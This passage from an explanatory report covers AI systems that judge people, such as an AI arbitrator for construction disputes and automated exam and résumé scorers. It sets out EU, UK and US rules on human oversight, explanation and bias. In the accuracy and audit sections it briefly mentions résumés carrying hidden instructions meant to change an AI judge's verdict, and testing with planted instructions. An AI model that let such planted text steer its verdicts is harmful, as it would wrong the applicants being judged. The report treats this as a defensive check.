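In arbitration, two sides agree to let a neutral person decide their dispute instead of a court. The decision is normally binding, and courts overturn it only on narrow grounds. On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international arm, the AAA-ICDR, began offering an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents without a hearing. They developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, according to *AI-Powered Construction Arbitration Launched by the American Arbitration Association*.

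The name is slightly misleading, because the software doesn't issue the award. As AAA-ICDR (2025) describes the process:

1. Both parties opt in. Otherwise the case goes through the ordinary process.
2. The AI reads the submissions and sets out its understanding of them.
3. The parties review that account and confirm it.
4. The AI evaluates the claims and drafts an award with reasons.
5. A human arbitrator revises the draft if necessary, then confirms and authorises it.

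The third step is unusual because it lets the parties correct the AI's account of their cases before it has reached any view of who should win. If a contractor claims $40,000 for extra work and the account leaves out an email in which the owner approved it, the contractor can point this out. Neither state's pupils can correct the engine's reading before it scores them. However, the step catches only misunderstandings of what each side submitted. A draft can describe both cases accurately and still weigh them badly, and the launch statement doesn't mention any chance for the parties to comment on the draft.

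Much therefore depends on the arbitrator. Experiments with other reviewers found that people who see an AI's answer first tend to stay close to it. Arbitrators may resist this better than crowd workers, since they are experts and have the whole file, but they may also have little time. Construction lawyers Evenchik, Brauer and Martin (2025), in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, point out that a single arbitrator usually handles such small disputes for a fixed fee. They ask whether AI can do justice in them and whether the parties will accept it. It would help if arbitrators had to read the documents and note a provisional result before opening the draft. It is unclear from the launch statement whether they do.

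The system has no published rubric like the states' scoring guides. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that developers trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. The system learns from past awards how arbitrators have decided, including any habits they share, much as a hiring tool can learn bias from an employer's old decisions. If arbitrators have tended to favour owners over subcontractors when there is little paperwork, a draft that does the same will look normal to the arbitrator who checks it.

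Consent is the strongest safeguard here. Mayer Brown (2025) quotes the association's Svetlana Gitman: "no one can force you to do it". The launch statement doesn't specify whether signing a contract clause before any dispute would count as opting in. If it did, a large builder could require small subcontractors to accept such a clause to get work.

Supporters stress how limited the first version is. Law360 (2025) calls it "intentionally very narrow" and presents it as a workflow that an arbitrator supervises. The association plans to extend it to other industries and larger claims. The association says in its launch statement that the narrow start allowed it to test accuracy, but it gives no results, such as how often the drafts reached the same outcome as a human arbitrator or how often arbitrators changed them.

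### The three systems compared

| | Massachusetts | Texas | AI arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the criteria | The state wrote the rubric, and the engine learned from human scores | Educators chose sample answers, the state approved the rubric, and the engine learned from human scores | Past arbitrators, through their awards, and experts who labelled examples |
| Who checks verdicts, and when | Scorers check 10% in grades 3 to 8 and all in grade 10, before results are final | Scorers check about 28%, before results are final | The parties check the AI's understanding, then an arbitrator checks every draft |
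| Fresh human decision | A district can report a suspect score before final results | On request, for $50 unless the score changes | Either party can refuse the AI at the start |
| Published error rates | Pre-launch tests in Rhode Island's report, and a count of 1,400 errors | Agreement with people on each question in 2024 | None in the launch statement |

The arbitrator has the most human review per case, but the public knows the least about how well it works. Texas has published the most, and its figures show that the engine's scores broadly match those people give, and that one essay in ten gets a zero without a person reading it. Massachusetts could produce similar figures cheaply by having people score a few thousand randomly chosen essays without seeing the engine's scores.

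Human review also works differently in the two systems. In Texas, a human score replaces the engine's only if it helps the pupil. This protects pupils who ask for a second reading, but it means the results can't be used to measure how often the engine scores too generously. In arbitration, the only human decision is made by someone who has already read the AI's draft. A party that wants a decision made without the AI has to ask for one before knowing how the AI would decide.

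In both states, people outside the scoring system reported the problems, because teachers could compare an essay with its score and districts could count how many scores rose when essays were rescored. Arbitration is usually private, so a contractor who loses sees one award and has nothing to compare it with. Only the association can tell whether the same mistake recurs across the drafts.

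## What does the law require when an automated judge affects a person?

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed rules on software that judges people. It covers AI systems sold or used in the EU, and systems elsewhere whose output people use there, so an American company that uses AI to rank applicants for a job in Dublin has to follow it. Its strictest rules, for "high-risk" systems, start in December 2027. Until then, people in Europe rely mainly on data protection law, which limits fully automated decisions. In the United States, the rules vary by state and city.

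The laws differ most in how human review affects a company's legal duties. Under data protection law, a company can often avoid the rules on automated decisions if a person really makes the decision. The AI Act makes human oversight one of many duties, and meeting it doesn't release anyone from the others.

### Which judges are high-risk under the AI Act?

Annex III, a list attached to the Act, sets out high-risk uses in eight areas. Four of the uses cover most of the judges of people described so far:

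| Use in Annex III | Example |
|---|---|
| Evaluating learning outcomes | An engine that scores state exams |
| Recruiting or selecting people | Software that sorts résumés |
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | A score that leads a bank to refuse a loan |
| Assisting courts, or similar work in alternative dispute resolution | An AI that drafts arbitration awards |

The list also includes decisions on public benefits, the pricing of life and health insurance, and the ranking of emergency calls. A judge that only checks film recommendations, such as Netflix's, is not on the list.

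According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an exam grader is high-risk if its marks count towards a final grade, even when a teacher sets that grade. A tool that only gives pupils feedback is not high-risk. Under the draft, a learning assistant that writes a report after each unit becomes high-risk if the teacher later uses those reports to decide grades. For credit, the high-risk category covers judgments about people, so it excludes a system that assesses only companies' accounts.

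Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers and schools from using AI that infers emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that scores a job applicant's enthusiasm from a video interview would probably break this rule. The ban does not cover software that looks for enthusiasm in a cover letter, because text is not biometric data, but that software would still be high-risk as a recruitment tool.

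### Does adding a human reviewer change the classification?

The Commission's draft states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system as high-risk, because the system's purpose stays the same whether or not a person checks its output. An automated judge that screens résumés for an employer is therefore still high-risk even if a recruiter approves every rejection.

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. The Act required the Commission to publish the guidelines by February 2026, but it didn't publish a draft until 19 May. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. That version doesn't seem to have appeared by early December.

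### The four exceptions

A system used for an Annex III purpose can escape the high-risk class if it does one of four limited jobs. The Commission's examples show how limited they are:

| Exception | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring documents, or labelling them "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
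| Finding patterns in past decisions | Flagging a teacher whose marks suddenly change | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing new marks |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions that apply | Recommending a result for the case |

An automated judge will rarely qualify for an exception, because its purpose is to evaluate an item. Even a system that fits an exception loses it if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance, reliability or behaviour. A résumé judge does this. The rule also protects staff. In one of the Commission's examples, software that looks for unusual hiring decisions is high-risk because it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process.

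One example is hard to reconcile with the rest. A human supervisor suspects a student of cheating in an online test and asks an AI system to confirm it. The system analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports whether they are consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts this system because it improves "previously completed" human work. Yet evaluating one student's behaviour in a way that may lead to a formal investigation looks a lot like profiling. The final guidelines may well drop or change this example.

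The company that supplies the system makes the first decision about whether an exception applies, and therefore about its own duties. It has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask for the document. An applicant has no obvious way to challenge the company's decision.

### When the judge checks another AI

Some automated judges assess an AI's verdicts on people rather than the people themselves. The draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. Without this rule, a company could split a résumé screener into small parts and claim an exception for each. A part is excluded from the combined system only if it is genuinely separable and contributes nothing to the examination of a case.

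The hospital that was hiring laboratory technicians could use a second judge in three ways:

- **Checking each score before a recruiter sees it.** This judge can change what happens to an applicant, so it is part of the high-risk system.
- **Choosing which files a recruiter reads.** This judge is probably part of the system too, because the files it doesn't choose keep the original verdict.
- **Measuring errors in last month's closed files.** This judge is probably outside the system if it runs separately and nobody uses its output to decide a case.

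The exception for finding patterns in past decisions doesn't obviously apply to the third judge, because it covers checks on a completed *human* assessment. An organisation that audits an AI's verdicts with another AI therefore has to show that the auditor is separable. This could discourage a useful safeguard, because being able to stop a wrong verdict before it takes effect makes an auditor more useful but also makes it high-risk.

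The same reasoning applies to judges of chatbots. GOVLLM's judges, which score chatbot answers against regulatory checklists, would become part of a high-risk system only if the chatbot's answers helped make decisions covered by Annex III and the scores influenced those decisions.

The Commission also exempts a program that averages a pupil's existing marks. But if an AI judge supplies those marks, the judge and the program count as one system, and the averaging is no longer exempt.

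### The employer may count as the supplier

The Act divides duties between the **provider**, who develops a system or has it developed, and the **deployer**, who uses it. The provider has more duties, including most of the testing and documentation.

An employer can become a provider without writing any software. Suppose it writes a hiring rubric and has a general-purpose chatbot score applicants against it. If the chatbot was not already high-risk, the employer has changed its intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The company that supplied the chatbot normally has to help with information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system.

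Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not be enough to protect the chatbot's maker, though. The European Commission would treat a general-purpose tool as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. For example, a company can't rely on terms that forbid hiring decisions if its advertisements show a recruiter using the tool to rank applicants.

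### What the provider has to do

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the current duties.

**Risk management (Article 9).** The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep reviewing them for as long as the system is in use. It must consider the effect on children, which matters for automated exam graders. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand.

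Such a threshold could require evidence, at 95% confidence, that a judge accepts at least 90% of suitable applicants. If the judge accepts 190 of 200 suitable people in a test, it passes, because the lower limit on its true acceptance rate is about 92%. If it accepts 184, or 92%, it fails, because the lower limit is only about 88%. Setting the threshold before the test stops the provider from choosing one that the judge has already met. The Act doesn't specify what the threshold should be.

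**Data (Article 10).** Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The duty also covers how people labelled the data, and the provider must look for bias that could lead to discrimination. A complete and accurate record of an employer's biased decisions would therefore not be enough.

To find such bias, an auditor may need sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health, which EU law normally restricts. Since July 2026, Article 4a has let both providers and deployers use these data to detect and correct bias if no other method would work. They have to protect the data and delete them afterwards. They also can't give "other parties" access, which may make it difficult to share the data with an outside auditor. Only providers of high-risk systems have a duty to look for bias.

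Under Articles 12 and 19, the system must record events automatically, and the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That may be too short for an applicant who only later learns that software was involved. The Act lists what logs must contain for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, but not for a résumé judge. A provider could therefore log when the judge ran without recording enough to reconstruct a verdict.

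**Accuracy and security (Article 15).** The system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life, and the instructions must declare that level and how the provider measured it. When appropriate, they must also describe how well the system works for particular groups. Because the provider chooses the measure, it could declare overall agreement and leave out fail-recall. The system must also withstand inputs designed to cause mistakes, which would include hidden instructions in a résumé.

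### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
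- stop it safely

The deployer's part, under Article 26, is to choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

It is unusual for a law to name automation bias, but a warning alone did not prevent discrimination in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. An organisation could train every reviewer on automation bias, record their attendance, and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

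The Act has a stronger rule for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act has no such rule for pupils or job applicants. The remedy with the best evidence is to have reviewers form a view before they see the system's answer, and the Act doesn't require this even for biometric matches.

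### What the deployer owes the person

A deployer must tell people when it uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make, or help make, decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using one at work. The deployer must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose.

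Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that assess credit or price life and health insurance must also assess how a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to describe who might be harmed, how people will oversee the system and how someone can complain. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do this, even though a wrong rejection can keep someone from getting a job.

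Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Saying "our software assessed your application" would not be enough, but the article doesn't require the deployer to disclose the rubric or let the person correct the file.

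### When do these duties start?

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

The delay doesn't cover the part of the Act that contains the right to an explanation, so the right has formally applied since August 2026. But it depends on the rule that defines a high-risk system, which doesn't apply until December 2027, so a rejected applicant probably can't use the right before then.

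If a supplier puts an AI system that judges résumés on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules don't apply to it until its design changes significantly, even if the supplier keeps selling the same model to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but private employers' systems have no such deadline.

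Updating the language model behind an automated judge, or editing its rubric, can change who passes. The regulation doesn't specify whether either counts as a significant change in design. If both do, companies have a reason to keep an outdated judge, but if neither does, a supplier could replace most of what determines a verdict and remain exempt.

Companies also lack detailed instructions. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard formally recognised by the EU, is legally presumed to meet the matching duty. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management, which concerns how a provider runs its organisation. The standards on other matters were still in development, so nobody yet has an official method for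 showing that a judge is accurate enough or that its reviewers are effective.

### When is a score already a decision?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and doesn't depend on the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

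Companies could try to avoid Article 22, which uses the word "solely", by having an employee approve each result. European data protection authorities don't accept token approval. In their guidelines on the article, they require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice made the rules on automated decisions even harder to avoid on 7 December 2023 in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA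 could refuse to explain it on the grounds that it had decided nothing.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells suitability scores to employers. The Court did not define how much reliance is "strong", though the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. Counting how often the outcome matches the score has the same weakness as the override rate. It is more informative to look at the files on which the recruiters' own grades, saved beforehand, differ from the judge's. These invented figures are for 1,000 files:

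| | Judge's verdict stands where both agreed (800 files) | Judge's verdict stands where they differed (200 files) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters who defer | 790 | 180 | 97% |
| Recruiters who decide for themselves | 790 | 60 | 85% |

Both overall figures are high, but the recruiters in the first row gave up their own view in 90% of disagreements, compared with 30% in the second row. No court has adopted this measure, but it is closer to what the ruling is about than a count of signatures.

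### What counts as an explanation?

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. On 27 February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. She couldn't understand a complicated formula, so that would not be enough, but the company might meet the requirement by telling her how different personal data would have changed the result. If a company considers part of the answer a trade secret, it must give that part to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

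Decisions by a language-model judge are harder to explain than those by a credit formula, because the judge's written reason may not describe the criteria behind the decision. An organisation can test the reason by changing the fact it mentions. If the written reason for rejecting an applicant is that they have two years of experience instead of three, the organisation can change the figure to three and run both versions several times. If the verdict doesn't depend on the years of experience, the explanation was wrong.

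### The British test

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The law permits more automated decisions than before, but keeps tight limits on those that use sensitive data. People can still demand information, give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

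The new wording improves on "solely" because it addresses the quality of the review, but it doesn't specify how to measure that quality. A recruiter who has to confirm 200 rejections in an hour has 18 seconds for each, hardly enough for a meaningful review. Ten minutes per file wouldn't guarantee one either, because people can spend longer on a task and still adopt most of an AI's suggestions, as participants did with GPT-4's in the experiment on labelling quotations.

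### California, Colorado and New York City

The United States has no general federal law on automated judges. **California** has the clearest definition of human involvement. Its privacy agency's rules, approved in September 2025, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. A decision falls outside the rules only if a person:

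1. knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
2. reviews and analyses that output and any other relevant information
3. has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to notify people beforehand, explain on request how the technology affected them, and in many cases let them opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. Separate civil rights rules have applied to Californian employers since October 2025. They require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months for logs. They also make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant if an applicant sues.

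Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, to assess the AI's impact, and to offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 to allow time for changes, so the 2024 text may not reflect an employer's current duties.

**New York City** requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools every year. Employers must publish the impact ratios for sex and for race or ethnicity, and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion or is used to overrule human conclusions. An employer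 that considers its tool one factor among several can therefore conclude that it needs no audit.

The evidence on enforcement is poor. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants across the websites of 391 employers. Many of the others may not have used a covered tool, but outsiders can't tell whether they did. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints, which don't work well when applicants can't tell that software rejected them.

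### Mobley v. Workday

American discrimination law applies to automated judges even where no special AI law does. Derek Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has a disability, argues that software from the company Workday discriminated against him. He says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs after applying through it. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

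Workday argued that it was not an employer. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. Both this court and the one in *SCHUFA* were unwilling to excuse a supplier merely because another company made the final decision.

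The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, offers guidance but can't enforce it. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations test systems in conditions similar to actual use, and define and document human oversight. Its 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluations covers testing language models. Neither document sets a maximum acceptable error rate for an automated judge used in decisions about people.

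### Are these duties workable, or do they invite token review?

The legal requirements are arguably workable because they are flexible. The AI Act mostly requires what is "appropriate" or proportionate, so a school needn't do the same as a bank. Much of the work is also ordinary good practice. Texas, for example, already draws random samples, compares its essay-scoring engine with human scorers and checks the results by group. An organisation that keeps such records would have to reorganise them for a regulator, but it wouldn't have to invent a new kind of audit.

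Green, however, objects that policies demand human oversight without evidence that people can provide it. Laws that let companies avoid requirements by involving a human make this problem worse. A company in Britain or California that adds a reviewer may not have to provide notices, opt-outs and appeals, so it has a financial reason to add the cheapest reviewer that a regulator will accept. The AI Act removes that incentive because adding a reviewer doesn't change a system's classification. But deployers can still meet the Act's oversight duty on paper with trained staff who have full authority and approve everything.

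Each view is partly right, but about different duties. Testing, logging and notifying people are workable requirements because an outsider can check whether a company has met them. Companies can much more easily satisfy human oversight rules in name only, because the laws describe the reviewer's training, powers and time, none of which shows how many errors the reviewer catches. California's definition is the best because it requires someone to analyse information beyond the automated judge's output, but a reviewer could do this and still be anchored by the verdict.

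Regulators could close most of this gap by asking for the results of tests with planted errors. That would add costs, and small employers might reasonably object that they review too few files to produce a reliable figure. Suppliers could run the tests for them with reviewers from several customers, though regulators would then learn little about any one employer's staff.

### Which audit evidence could meet each duty?

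No regulator has approved the evidence in this table as sufficient. It matches each duty with the most direct check from the earlier sections:

| Duty | Audit evidence | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks (AI Act, Article 9) | Error limits set before testing, with the results | How much risk is acceptable |
| Use suitable data (Article 10) | Records of who labelled what, blind relabelling of a sample, and counts by group | How representative is "sufficiently" |
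| Keep logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Reconstruction of randomly chosen past verdicts | What a résumé or exam log must contain |
| Be accurate (Article 15) | Fail-recall and pass-recall on fresh items, by group and version | The "appropriate" level |
| Resist manipulation (Article 15) | Share of planted instructions that change a verdict | The acceptable share |
| Allow effective oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Share of planted errors caught, and of correct verdicts overturned | How to measure it, and the lowest acceptable rate |
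| Keep reviewers aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Reviewers' verdicts with and without sight of the judge's | How to measure awareness |
| Tell people about the system (Article 26) | A sample of cases checked for a notice | Very little |
| Explain the decision (Article 86 and the GDPR) | Repeated runs with the stated reason changed | When an explanation is "meaningful" |
| Have a person really decide (GDPR, UK and California) | Grades saved before seeing the verdict, and who prevails in disagreements | How much reliance is too much |

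Organisations have accepted measures for accuracy and lack only an official threshold. They have no accepted measures for the duties of effective oversight, awareness of automation bias, meaningful explanation and real human involvement. These four duties matter most to someone the judge has wrongly rejected, because they determine whether anybody notices the mistake and whether the person learns enough to challenge it.
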